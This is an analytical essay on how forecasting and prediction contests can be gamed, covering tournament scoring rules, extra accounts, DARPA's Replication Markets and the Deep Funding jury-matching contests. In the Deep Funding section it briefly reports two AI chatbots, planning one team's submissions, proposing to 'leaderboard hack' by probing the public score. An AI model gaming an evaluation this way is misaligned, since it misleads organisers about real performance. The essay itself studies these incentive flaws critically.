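In a simulated tournament with five questions, a perfect forecaster competed with 30 others for a place in the top three. When she reported honestly, she succeeded 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting her forecast on one question raised her success rate to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful contestants were skilled forecasters who changed the forecast closest to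 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones.

**Copying the crowd.** Some scoring systems add up the differences between a forecaster's penalty and the average penalty of the others, which can reward copying. Suppose two people say 60% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 70%. If the event happens, their penalties average 0.10 and the copier's is 0.09. If it doesn't, theirs average 0.50 and the copier's is 0.49. The copier gains 0.01 either way without knowing anything about the question. The bonus in the Foretold trial avoided this by using the score of the average forecast instead of the average of the scores.

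Metaculus's points system also rewarded copying, because forecasters usually lost points only if they were both confident and wrong. Lawsen or Sempere (the paper doesn't say which), a top-50 forecaster on the site, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on every question. At least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

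If a site ranks people by their average penalty, people can improve their rank by avoiding uncertain questions. Someone whose average is 0.16 does better by skipping every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Adding up scores instead of averaging them removes this incentive, but it also makes copying the crowd on every question worthwhile.

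As in the Foretold trial, contestants in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which offered $50,000 in prizes, had a reason not to share what they knew. The first round attracted so few forecasts that the organisers made each participant publish at least three comments in later rounds. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time after realising that it was better not to share. Nine of the top ten had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast.

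**Counting early answers too heavily.** Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged a forecaster's penalty over the time a question was open. This sounds harmless, but some questions close early if the event happens. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". A forecast p for the first two weeks counts in full if the event happens, but for only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. The expected penalty from those weeks is

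0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report 74%. The fix is to weight each day by the question's planned length, even if it closes early. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and had raised it during the original IARPA tournament, but other participants had voted against correcting it. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

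The remedies Sempere and Lawsen suggest include paying a team according to its joint score, so that members want to share information, and filling in the crowd's median wherever someone skips a question. They also favour lottery prizes, but warn that people won't work hard if everyone's odds of winning are too similar, and will go back to distorting their forecasts if the odds favour the leaders too strongly.

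### One person, several entries

Extra accounts make the top-prize rule much easier to exploit. In the contest where twenty people believed each paper had a 70% chance of a high score, Ruth won 38% of the time by reporting 71%. If she also reports 69% from a second account, that account beats the honest predictors whenever six or fewer of the ten reviewed papers get high scores. Her two accounts together win 73% of the time, and the honest predictors can win only when exactly seven papers get high scores. She doesn't need to know more than they do or guess which papers Samantha will review.

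In a 2018 version of their paper, Witkowski and colleagues show that this advantage can keep even a perfect forecaster from ever winning. Suppose two rivals copy her answers on every question but one. On that question, one rival says 0% and the other says 100%, so one of them beats her whatever happens. One person could easily submit both rival entries, and the basketball contest that Landgraf won allowed every participant two entries.

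Checking questions at random offers some protection against this second trick, since the question on which the two accounts disagree may not be checked. But it doesn't stop Ruth, because she shifts her forecasts on all the papers.

Lotteries are also vulnerable to people who enter with several accounts. Under ELF, every contestant starts with an equal chance of winning. If Ruth enters ten accounts against nineteen other people and submits the same honest forecast from each, she has about a 34% chance of the prize, instead of the 5% she would have with one account. Under WOMAC, matching accounts that reached the top 5% would help set the standard for one another's scores.

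Sempere and Lawsen point out that on platforms that reward people for doing better than average, someone can use extra accounts to post bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, which lowers the average score and improves her relative standing. This works best on questions that few other people have answered. An organiser who offers a valuable prize therefore has to verify that each entrant is a different person, whichever rule she chooses.

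## Replication Markets: forecasting thousands of findings to be paid on a few

A replication tests a published claim again with independent evidence. Replications are slow and expensive, and nobody could afford one for every paper in the social sciences. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to look for cheaper ways of telling which findings deserve trust. One of its teams, Replication Markets, invited volunteers to forecast whether 3,000 published claims would replicate, though the programme would test only a small share of them.

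### From 3,000 forecasts to 37 results

The team split the claims into ten rounds of about 300, starting in August 2019. Each round had a week of surveys, then two weeks of trading in a prediction market. In their call for participants, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), the organisers expected about 500 forecasters. They planned to pay out more than $100,000 and to have about 200 claims chosen at random for testing.

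The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, coordinated the replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the final count for the whole programme.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| SCORE's sample, from 62 journals | 3,900 |
| Forecasts from Replication Markets | 3,000 |
| Eligible for replication | 1,500 |
| Replication started | 198 |
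| Replication completed | 164 |
| Replications used to score the forecasts | 37 |

A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 49.3% of the 164 papers replicated. (When a paper had several tested claims, each counted as a fraction.)

COVID-19 restrictions delayed completion of the replications until 2022, according to *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis by a member of the forecasting team. People who traded in the first round therefore had to wait more than two years for all their bets to be settled. They also made forecasts in the later rounds without knowing how their earlier ones had turned out, so they couldn't correct their mistakes.

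### What the surveys and the markets rewarded

The project had to award the survey prizes before the replications were finished, so it based them on a *surrogate score*, a form of peer prediction. This score uses other forecasters' answers as a rough guess at the missing result and corrects for how often such guesses are wrong. If the correction is accurate, a forecaster gets the same score on average as she would have from the real result.

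In practice, a surrogate score rewards forecasts that fit what other people's answers imply. Suppose most participants judge a claim by its *p-value*, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. Someone who does the same will score well. Someone who finds a serious flaw in the method may lose points unless other people have noticed it too. P-values could play the same role as neatness did for Ana and Ben.

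The markets' payouts did depend on the replications. Their design built on four earlier projects, which Gordon and colleagues (2021) pool in *Predicting replicability*. Traders in those projects bought and sold contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. An automated dealer set the prices with the logarithmic rule described for the Foretold trial. Those markets covered 103 findings, all of which had a replication attempt. In Replication Markets, most claims would never be tested, and traders could earn something only on those that were.

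Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote on his blog that each claim's starting price was set from the original study's p-value using a two-step decision tree. This model had been 60 to 70% accurate. Starting from an informed price saves the organiser money, because traders earn nothing for information the p-value already provides.

However, the prize money was small for the amount of work. The $100,000 came to about $33 for each of the 3,000 claims. If ten people had each spent half an hour on every claim, they would have worked 15,000 hours for less than $7 an hour. The scheme could attract careful reading only if few people did it or if the readers enjoyed it.

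### How traders made money

The best-known account comes from the blogger behind Fantastic Anachronism, who reported winning about $10,000. He skimmed 2,578 papers in a year, spending about two and a half minutes on each. He came first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds.

At two and a half minutes per paper, he spent about 107 hours skimming and earned roughly $93 an hour, not counting the time he spent trading. Few others can have done as well, because with 500 participants the planned prize money averaged about $200 each, or less than $2 an hour for the same amount of skimming.

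Six wins in ten rounds are too many for luck. They show that he was good at the game, but not how well he judged the papers. He listed these placings about a year after the first round, long before the delayed replications could settle the bets.

The logarithmic pricing rule, which pays traders for how far they improve the price, explains why skimming paid better than reading. Suppose a claim starts at 40%, and a quick look at the sample size and the topic suggests 60%. A trader who moves the price to 60%, and is right about the odds, expects to gain

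0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081

Now suppose someone else reads the whole paper and concludes that the probability is really 65%. If she trades after the skimmer, she expects to gain only

0.65 × ln(0.65/0.6) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.4) = 0.005

She has done far more work for about a fifteenth of the money. If she had agreed with the skimmer, she would have earned nothing. A trader earns well from reading a paper only when it changes her first impression, and she can't know in advance which papers those will be.

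Trading early also helps, because the first trader to make an obvious correction takes the whole gain from it. Twardy advised people who arrived late to a well-traded market to pause and ask why the price was where it was, since it might reflect a long exchange between opposing views or a single wild trade.

Traders could also profit from wild trades without doing any reading. Twardy described a trader called "faber" in SciCast, an earlier forecasting market, who made much of his money with a simple program that looked for wild trades by new accounts and reversed them halfway. An earlier version of the program had lost thousands of points to a clever opponent.

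A trader in one of the earlier replication markets described a slower method in 2017. He wrote down his own price for every study, compared it with the market's in a spreadsheet and bet where the two differed most. If he gave a study a 5% chance of replicating and the market price was 95%, he expected to make 90 cents per share. If his price was 50% and the market's was 15%, he expected to make 35 cents. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it gives a trader little reason to look further into claims where the price already seems about right.

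Twardy's other suggestion was to start from the replication rate of the claim's field, taken from earlier projects or from forecasts the participants had made before the first round. Gordon reports that in those forecasts, participants expected rates to differ between fields and to rise over time. In the replications, success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the differences between fields and between years weren't statistically significant. Real differences could still exist, since the figure for education is based on only 13 papers.

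### How often the forecasts were right

SCORE had a second team of human forecasters, repliCATS, which assessed the same 3,000 papers through structured group discussion instead of trading. Mody and colleagues compare the two teams in the preprint *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. They checked the forecasts against 37 independent replications with high statistical power (a high chance of detecting the original effect if it was real).

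| Median result, with range | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |

The hit rate is the share of claims on which the forecast was on the correct side. AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. (The April 2026 overview by the Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, gives the best hit rates as 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, the reverse of the order in the preprint.)

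The forecasts were clearly better than guessing, but 37 results are too few to show by how much. A hit rate of 73% means about 27 correct out of 37, with a 95% interval from 57% to 85%. The ranges in the table are narrower because they don't include this uncertainty. The two teams' median hit rates differ by about two claims, which is too small a difference to show whether markets or discussions work better. SCORE would have needed about 300 replications to estimate a hit rate of 73% to within five percentage points.

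The earlier markets are somewhat reassuring, because they also had a hit rate of 73%, over 103 findings. In a smaller, less encouraging study, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. For surveys, the correlation was 0.26, and the interval included zero. They conclude that running a replication is far more informative than predicting one.

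A hit rate also counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities were calibrated. The earlier markets were too optimistic, putting 72 of the 103 findings above 50% when only 47 of those replicated. Forecasts below 50% were more reliable, as 28 of those 31 findings failed to replicate. The trader who kept the spreadsheet saw the same pattern in his previous market, where nothing priced below 40% replicated, but the study with the highest price, 88%, also failed.

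The 37 results from Replication Markets are too few for a useful test of calibration. If the organisers sorted them into four groups by price, each group would have about nine claims. In a group with a true replication rate of 50%, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere between 20% and 80%.

Replications can give wrong results. If one in ten did, someone who was right about 80% of findings would appear to be right about only 74%. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of success to their results and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested these methods in a numerical study modelled on the SCORE data. At typical sample sizes, none could reliably determine from one original study and one replication whether a finding had replicated.

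This matters less for paying forecasters, because the organisers asked them to predict whether a replication would find a significant result in the same direction, and that outcome is clear even when the truth of the finding is uncertain. But a reader who wants to know whether a finding is true should trust the forecasts less than their hit rate suggests.

### Comparisons with simple rules and machines

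The market's 73% hit rate is less impressive given that the two-step rule behind its starting prices had been right 60 to 70% of the time. On 37 claims, the rule would get 22 to 26 right, compared with 27 for the market, so the volunteers' surveys, trading and skimming may have added one to five correct predictions. This comparison is rough because the rule's accuracy comes from other studies. A fairer test would compare the starting and final prices of the same 37 claims against their replication results.

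Twardy had noticed the problem in the earlier markets, where a simple model based on p-values did nearly as well as the traders. He guessed that Replication Markets had "probably" done worse than those markets. Its hit rate turned out to be the same as theirs, so his guess looks too pessimistic, but there are so few results that it could still be correct.

More elaborate programs did worse than the simple rule. SCORE funded three teams to build automated systems, one of which used a prediction market populated by bots. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' forecasts roughly followed the distribution of human judgments but didn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Without the human forecasters' ability to make that distinction, the systems are no use for choosing which papers to trust.

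Later programs have improved. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public contest for automated forecasts. One of its measures was the average squared error, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who always predicts 50%.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a squared error below 0.25 | none | nearly all |
| Median hit rate | 51% | 63% |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 |

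The organisers say that the best models in the second round matched or beat earlier efforts. The typical model still did worse than the human teams, although the models and the teams forecast different claims. A third round, whose results Tyner published in August 2026, used 41 claims. That is again too few to separate close competitors, because a hit rate measured on so few claims is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

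If programs can match the traders at almost no cost, an organiser could use the programs' forecasts as starting prices and pay people only for improving on them. But those starting prices would be less obviously wrong, so people who skim quickly would have less to correct.

### Feasibility decided which claims to test

SCORE randomly selected 600 candidates for replication from its stratified random sample of 3,900 papers. A second phase added 900 more without another random draw, but about nine-tenths of the claims SCORE tested came from the first 600.

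The next step is where "random sampling is lost", as Tyner and colleagues put it, because the organisers had to match each paper with a team that had the expertise, money and time to replicate it. They found no such team for most papers, and some replications started but never finished.

| Field | Eligible papers | Completed | Share completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 294 | 36 | 12% | 47.2% |
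| Economics | 255 | 24 | 9% | 42.5% |
| Education | 172 | 13 | 8% | 63.1% |
| Political science | 212 | 15 | 7% | 52.0% |
| Psychology | 369 | 58 | 16% | 49.0% |
| Sociology | 198 | 18 | 9% | 51.1% |

An eligible psychology paper was more than twice as likely to get a completed replication as one in political science. Traders couldn't have known these figures, but they could have guessed the pattern, since a short online experiment is easier to repeat than a survey that follows families for ten years. A trader with limited points would do better to bet on the experiment, because a correct bet on the survey would probably never pay. Traders therefore had the least reason to work on the claims that are hardest to replicate, where a forecast would be most useful.

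The organiser can easily correct for the uneven coverage of fields by giving each field the weight it had among the eligible papers. A completed political science paper then counts for about fourteen papers, and a completed psychology paper for about six. This is inverse-probability weighting again, and it raises the overall success rate only from 49.3% to 49.9%.

Weighting can't correct for differences within a field. Cheap experiments may replicate less often than expensive ones, or forecasters may judge them better because more forecasters have run such experiments. Tyner and colleagues concede that it is easy to think of reasons why resource-intensive research might be more replicable, less replicable or no different. The data can't show which is true, because 1,336 of the 1,500 eligible papers have no completed replication. If all of those would have failed, the true success rate would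 be about 5%, and if all would have succeeded, about 94%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the untested papers.

The same gap affects the forecasts. The 73% hit rate is an estimate for the kind of claim that somebody could replicate. Extending it to the rest of the 3,000 claims assumes that traders were equally good at judging claims they had less reason to study.

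Some projects use market prices to choose which findings to check. *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments*, from the Center for Open Science, describes a market with 162 social scientists in which the 12 highest-priced and 12 lowest-priced studies were selected for replication, along with two picked at random. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. This gap overstates how well the market would do on an average study, because it reflects only the studies with the most extreme prices. Choosing by price also gives traders a reason to move a study's price to get it into or out of the tested group.

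SCORE could have kept a random draw by finding replication teams before trading began. The organisers would recruit teams for, say, 400 papers, tell traders which papers these were, and draw the tests from that list after the market closed. Every listed claim would then have the same chance of a test, apart from replications that failed to finish. Accuracy on the tested claims would be a fair estimate for the whole list, but traders would have no reason to forecast the other 2,600.

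## Deep Funding: models paid for matching a jury

Deep Funding, which began in December 2024, divides money among the open-source projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Contestants submit models that estimate how much credit each project deserves, and a jury of people who know the software judges some of the projects. The contestants whose models come closest to the jury's judgments win prizes. The organisers took the idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who suggested using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

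A juror can compare two projects in minutes, while a replication takes months. Deep Funding should therefore be able to run far more checks than Replication Markets could, but its organisers have struggled to find jurors.

### How a jury's answers become money

The scheme treats Ethereum's software as a graph. At the top are projects such as go-ethereum, a program that computers run to take part in the network. Each of them has *dependencies*, which are other projects whose code it uses. The organisers need three sets of numbers:

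- each top-level project's share of the money, w
- its *originality*, o, which is the fraction of its share that it keeps
- the fraction of the remainder that each of its dependencies receives, v

A dependency then gets

payment = pool × w × (1 − o) × v

The organisers' status report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, gives an example with a pool of $350,000. If go-ethereum's share is 10% and its originality is 80%, it earns $35,000, keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000. Real shares are smaller. The two leading projects had 3.3% and 3.1% when the report came out.

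To find the top-level shares, a juror looks at two projects and says which is more valuable to Ethereum, and how many times more valuable. Contestants describe the next step in a forum thread, *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. If a juror says that A is worth k times as much as B, the organisers look for scores x such that

x(A) − x(B) ≈ ln k

The organisers fit the scores to all the comparisons at once. A project with score x then gets a share equal to exp(x) divided by the sum of exp(x) over all projects. Jurors contradict one another, so no set of scores fits every answer, and the organisers use the *Huber loss*, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. This limits how far one extreme answer can pull the result.

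### The contests

Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software, held a related forecasting contest in early 2025. It gave data scientists 36 hours to predict how its 23rd round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million among the applicants. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, 11 valid entries competed for prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. David Gasquez won with an error of 0.016, ahead of two entries at 0.0173 and 0.018. The last-placed entry's error was 0.034, and random guessing would have given about 0.04.

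This contest needed no spot-checks, because the round produced a result for every project. Random guessing is a very easy baseline to beat. The winning models relied on features such as how many people had donated to a project and how much each had given in past rounds. A fairer baseline would have repeated each project's share from the previous round.

The retrospective suggests that if someone manipulated a round with fake donors, organisers could use the winning forecast instead of the real result. This might discourage manipulation, but a model trained on past rounds also learns from any manipulation in them.

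The first full trial of Deep Funding, in late 2025, covered 45 projects and attracted 30 entries. The organisers divided the trial's money according to the winning model, so its errors directly affected the payments.

The $350,000 round is part of Gitcoin's 24th round, GG24. This time, a betting market sets the payments, and a contest on Pond, a machine-learning platform, is meant to find good model builders. The contest had separate levels for the top-level shares, originality and dependencies. The dependency level offered prizes of $2,500, $1,500 and $1,000. Another $10,000 went to the best write-ups across all levels, and anyone who didn't publish a write-up was ineligible for any prize.

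The organisers also used the trial's winning model to choose many of the projects that could take part in GG24. They carried over 44 projects from the trial and collected 201 new candidates, from which the model picked 80. The organisers removed 27 of these by hand and added their own project, which made 98. No juror saw the 121 candidates the model rejected, so the jury's answers can't show whether it was wrong about them. Checking a few of those candidates at random would have shown how often it was wrong.

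The prizes were small for the work involved. The dependency contest had at least 51 entrants, since one reported being in 51st place, so the $5,000 came to less than $100 each. One contestant, Ash, spent more than two months on it. In a reply under the retrospective, an organiser said that data scientists found such contests fun, but wondered whether anyone would enter without prize money.

Write-up prizes don't necessarily reward work on the predictions. The entrant ron12-max submitted weights for all three levels with pages of careful mathematics. But the comparisons behind them came from a formula that scrambles the projects' names into numbers, so the predictions were no better than random. The entrant openly called the formula a placeholder for a real model in the write-up.

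### Counting the jurors

Allan Niemerg built Verdict, the tool jurors use to give their answers for GG24. His *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026) and the organisers' posts give several different counts, mostly because the counts cover different things.

| Published figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|
| About 650 comparisons from 45 jurors | The trial, over about nine months |
| 700 comparisons between 45 projects | The trial, rounded up or including unpublished answers |
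| 628 rows, or 627 comparisons | The public file from the trial, with and without its header line |
| 407 comparisons | The part of that file used for training and the public score |
| About 500 evaluations from 50 evaluators | GG24, including people who didn't finish |
| About 20 jurors and 50 logins | GG24, with those who finished counted separately |

An organiser confirmed to a reader that the 407 comparisons exclude those used for the final ranking. By subtraction, the trial's final ranking used about 220. The organiser also said more comparisons were in reserve, which may explain the figure of 700.

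The GG24 figures are consistent if the "50 evaluators" are the people who logged in. The 500 evaluations consist of about 200 comparisons between top-level projects, 240 judgments on dependencies and 50 on originality. The organisers ask each juror for ten comparisons and three originality scores, so 20 jurors who finished would have supplied the 200 comparisons.

Finding those 20 took a lot of effort. Niemerg launched Verdict publicly in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. Many people visited, but few finished. Most of the data came through personal messages to people the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, already knew. Almost all the judgments on dependencies came from his meetings or calls with a project's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code.

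Predictors compete for prizes, while jurors, who are much scarcer, earn only recognition. The organisers say each question takes 2 to 20 minutes, so the full set of 13 takes from about half an hour to more than four hours.

In the trial, jurors compared random pairs, but in GG24 they partly choose which projects to judge. Each juror first picks the three projects she considers most valuable, then gets seven random ones, any of which she can swap for another. This deliberately collects more data on the projects that will receive the most money. But it also means jurors tend to judge projects they already know, and contestants can guess which projects will get the most attention.

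A committee of three decides which comparisons count, based on how well the jurors explain them. The organisers call this a stopgap and acknowledge that the committee has a lot of power. Selecting well-argued answers may reduce noise, but people often find an argument stronger when they agree with its conclusion. The final verdicts could therefore partly reflect the committee's own views. Publishing the rejected comparisons would let outsiders check for this.

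### How much one juror's answer tells us

In the trial, jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. Two random jurors would disagree about that often if 72% of jurors favoured one project in a typical pair. A model that always picked the majority's choice would then match a single juror only 72% of the time.

The median juror said one project was 5 times as valuable as the other. In the scores that best fit all the answers, the median ratio was 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overstated differences by a factor of roughly three, partly because they had no reference point for a reasonable ratio.

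Disagreement alone could explain most of this gap. Suppose all jurors say "five times", but they split 72 to 28 over which project is ahead. The average of their logarithms is

0.72 × ln 5 − 0.28 × ln 5 = 0.71

which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. Each juror may sincerely believe in a fivefold difference, and the fit would still come out close to 1.8. The two explanations call for different remedies. If jurors exaggerate, better reference points would help. If they disagree about what matters to Ethereum, the organisers need more jurors, or a more precise question.

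In the trial, one juror rated Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum programs, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing and testing them. That answer had a large effect on the fit, which gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money. The juror could not see this effect.

One extreme answer can change the result a lot. Suppose four jurors say A is twice as valuable as B and a fifth says 999 times. Minimizing squared error averages the logarithms of their answers, which gives a ratio of 6.9. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, gives 2.6 because the other four answers outweigh the fifth. If hardly anyone else has judged a project, one juror can still decide its share, even with the Huber loss.

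Contestants may have learned from that single answer. The entrant collinsaondongu gave each top-level project a score by hand and turned the scores into shares with

share = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all projects

A lower T gives more to the leaders. Each time the entrant lowered T, from 35 to 4, the public score improved, and Solidity's share reached about 37%. The entrant concluded that the jury valued Solidity far above the rest. If the public score included the trial's comparisons, some of that improvement may have come from the juror who wrote 999.

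The organisers considered dropping the ratio and asking only which project is more valuable. They kept it because they feared that the shares would otherwise bunch together, which would reward anyone who split one project into several.

### Verdicts that start from an AI's suggestions

Comparing dependencies is harder for jurors, because a project may have 70 of them. In the trial, maintainers compared dependencies in pairs, but the lists contained so much irrelevant software that the task seemed absurd. Niemerg therefore had an AI program search each project's code for the dependencies it really used, which reduced the list from 13,099 links to 5,314. A language model then compared random pairs of the remaining dependencies, and a Huber fit turned its answers into weights.

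In Verdict, maintainers see these weights already filled in and change the ones they disagree with. Niemerg reports that they corrected perhaps four to seven entries. Several maintainers said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. One maintainer argued for giving a dependency more weight because of upcoming work that the AI had no information about.

The contest's data folder also contained the pre-filled weights. Anas, an entrant in the forum thread, reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few values, and so used these weights as the "strongest prior" for the jurors' verdicts.

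The results support this strategy. For each project, the contest adds up the absolute differences between the model's weights and the jury's, then averages these totals over the projects it scores. Half of this score is the fraction of credit that the model puts on the wrong dependencies. Giving every dependency the same weight scored 1.54, so 77% of the credit was in the wrong place. Anas gives an error of 1.037 for the AI's pre-filled weights alone, apparently the total for three projects, which would make the contest score about 0.35. Someone who submitted those weights unchanged would therefore have put 83% of the credit where the jury did.

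This agreement could mean that the AI is good at the task, or that maintainers left most of its suggestions alone. The jury weights the organisers later released suggest that at least some maintainers left them alone. For Prysm, a program that helps run the Ethereum network, the top four dependencies have weights of 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, which look like numbers a person typed in. The fifth has 3.63%, and the rest fall to tiny fractions that nobody would choose by hand. These smaller weights are probably the AI's suggestions, rescaled to fit.

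The organisers could separate the two explanations by giving some maintainers a blank table, or one with a few weights changed, and seeing how far their answers moved. Without such a test, a good score on the dependencies doesn't show that a model weights them well.

In another entrant's model, three features based on the pre-filled weights accounted for 77% of the predictive gain. The entrant conceded that the model was "essentially a rank-calibrator", meaning it mostly adjusted the AI's ranking.

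Jurors who compare top-level projects also see an AI recommendation, with a winner, a ratio and a short explanation. The recommendations are based on weights by David Gasquez, who won the GG23 forecast. Niemerg told the language model that writes them to depart from these weights less than 10% of the time. Gasquez also competed in GG24, and if jurors follow the recommendations, models that resemble his weights will score better. His weights were public, so any contestant could use them, but a good score for a model that resembles them is weak evidence that it judges projects well.

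The AI's dependency weights also set the opening prices of the betting market. An error in them can therefore pass to the jury and then to the payments, unless a maintainer or a trader catches it.

### A public score based on three projects

In the dependency contest, entrants had to set weights for 3,677 links across 83 projects. They could submit three files a day and saw a public score for each. The score used only 162 links from three projects: Prysm, Hardhat (a toolkit for developers) and Checkpointz (a service that helps new computers join the network). Entrants didn't know this at first, but Anas noticed that changing the weights for other projects didn't change the score.

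Because only three projects count toward the score, entrants can find the answers by trial and error. Suppose an entrant moves 3% of a project's credit from dependency A to dependency B. The score improves by 0.02 if A had too much credit and B too little, gets worse by 0.02 if the reverse was true, and stays the same if the project isn't one of the three. An entrant can also change half of the projects at once to see whether any of them count. Finding all three this way takes roughly twenty submissions, or about a week.

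Several entrants did something similar. The team Omniacs.DAO let two AI chatbots plan its submissions. According to the team's write-up, the chatbots wanted to "leaderboard hack a bit", and the team didn't stop them. They made small changes to the pre-filled weights, watched the score, and narrowed the search to a few projects whose weights affected it. The team scored 0.3428, hardly better than the pre-filled weights. Others did better. Ash made more than 50 submissions and got stuck at about 0.27. An entrant whose website carries the name carlbarr422 reached 0.1877, and another, James, led the leaderboard for some days with 0.1637.

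James's score means that 8% of the credit for the three projects was in the wrong place, compared with 17% for the pre-filled weights. The improvement may reflect some insight into what maintainers value, but someone could also achieve it by learning about these three projects from the scores, without getting better at predicting the other 80.

### After the organisers released the answers

Shortly before the contest was due to close on 19 May 2026, the organisers published the jury's weights for all 162 links and extended the deadline by a week. Carlbarr422 says they did this for fairness. Some people had been studying the public score for weeks, and a few had used several accounts to get more attempts. Publishing the weights removed their advantage but also made the public score useless, because anyone could copy the 162 numbers into a file and score 0.0000. James, who had just lost his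 lead, wrote that he wasn't sure how the organisers would now choose the winners.

Many entrants then trained their models on the released answers. The best evidence of how such models perform on other projects comes from tests in which an entrant fits a model to two of the three projects and predicts the third. The entrant bobs tested three models this way, and Ash tested one. The table shows their results on the contest's scale, where lower is better.

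| Prediction | Score after fitting to all three projects | Average score on a project left out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.54 | 1.54 (no fitting) |
| Pre-filled weights, unchanged | 0.35 | 0.35 (no fitting) |
| Ash's feature model | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| bobs: decision trees | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| bobs: neural network | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| bobs: simple model with hand-set rules | 1.15 | 1.60 |

The decision trees seem excellent when tested on the answers they were trained on, but on a new project they do only slightly better than equal weights, and the simple model does slightly worse. Three projects are too few to learn from, and bobs calls the results on unseen projects "not pretty".

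Ash's model does much better on a project left out of the fitting. It uses 22 features, including how many of a project's source files use each dependency. Language models had rated a tool called chai as unimportant to Hardhat because programmers mostly use it for testing, but Ash found it in 161 of Hardhat's files, and the jury gave it 6% of the credit.

However, Ash's test is less independent than it looks, because Ash had added several features to correct particular mistakes on these three projects. The project left out of the fitting had therefore already influenced the model's design. The model was still no better than the AI's suggestions.

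Ash later reached 0.0753 by asking a language model to allocate the weights directly. Ash writes that the model "independently produced" them. But the instructions for Prysm included the jury's own numbers, stating that the top three dependencies were equally important, at about 0.20 each, and that another deserved about 0.0002. One language model returned 0.154 for each of the top three, and Ash preferred another that returned 0.20. The resulting score measures how well that model follows instructions and is no evidence of how well it predicts juries. To Ash's credit, the write-up includes the instructions, so readers can check this.

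The released answers also led to theories that don't fit even three projects. Ash told the language model to discount dependencies that belong to the same organisation as the project, since that organisation already had funding. This fits Prysm and Hardhat but not Checkpointz, whose second most important dependency, with 25% of the credit, comes from the same organisation.

Other theories were about the jurors' attitude to money. Hardhat depends on TypeScript, a programming language from Microsoft, but the correct weight for it was zero. Bobs inferred that jurors were considering who needed funding as well as whose code mattered. Carlbarr422 treated the zero as one of the contest's special rules, but had a separate theory that the jurors were independent developers who would favour small community projects. Both entrants built models that gave less to large companies. If bobs is right, the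 jury wasn't quite answering the organisers' question about value, and the best predictors were those who understood how its answers departed from that question.

The final ranking depends on jury data that the organisers withheld. Contestants prepared for it by submitting several different models. One contestant, bobs, reported that earlier submissions were nearly identical on the hidden links, with a correlation of about 0.99. He submitted three models designed to disagree, and described one as a hedge. Another contestant, Carlbarr422, prepared 17 files and found that they amounted to only about three distinct approaches.

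Like Ruth's second account, this makes sense under a top-prize rule, but it is less useful to the organisers, who wanted each contestant's best estimate. Because the entries were so similar, small differences in the hidden data could also decide the prizes.

### Cheating and playing to win

Of these tactics, only using several accounts clearly breaks the rules, because it gets around the limit of three submissions a day. Carlbarr422's report of this is second-hand, so the number of people who did it is uncertain.

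The rest was a rational response to the contest. The organisers supplied the pre-filled weights, showed the public score and released the answers, so an entrant who ignored them would have been at a disadvantage. The 162 copied answers were the correct predictions for those links. The harm comes from treating the resulting score as evidence that a model can judge software.

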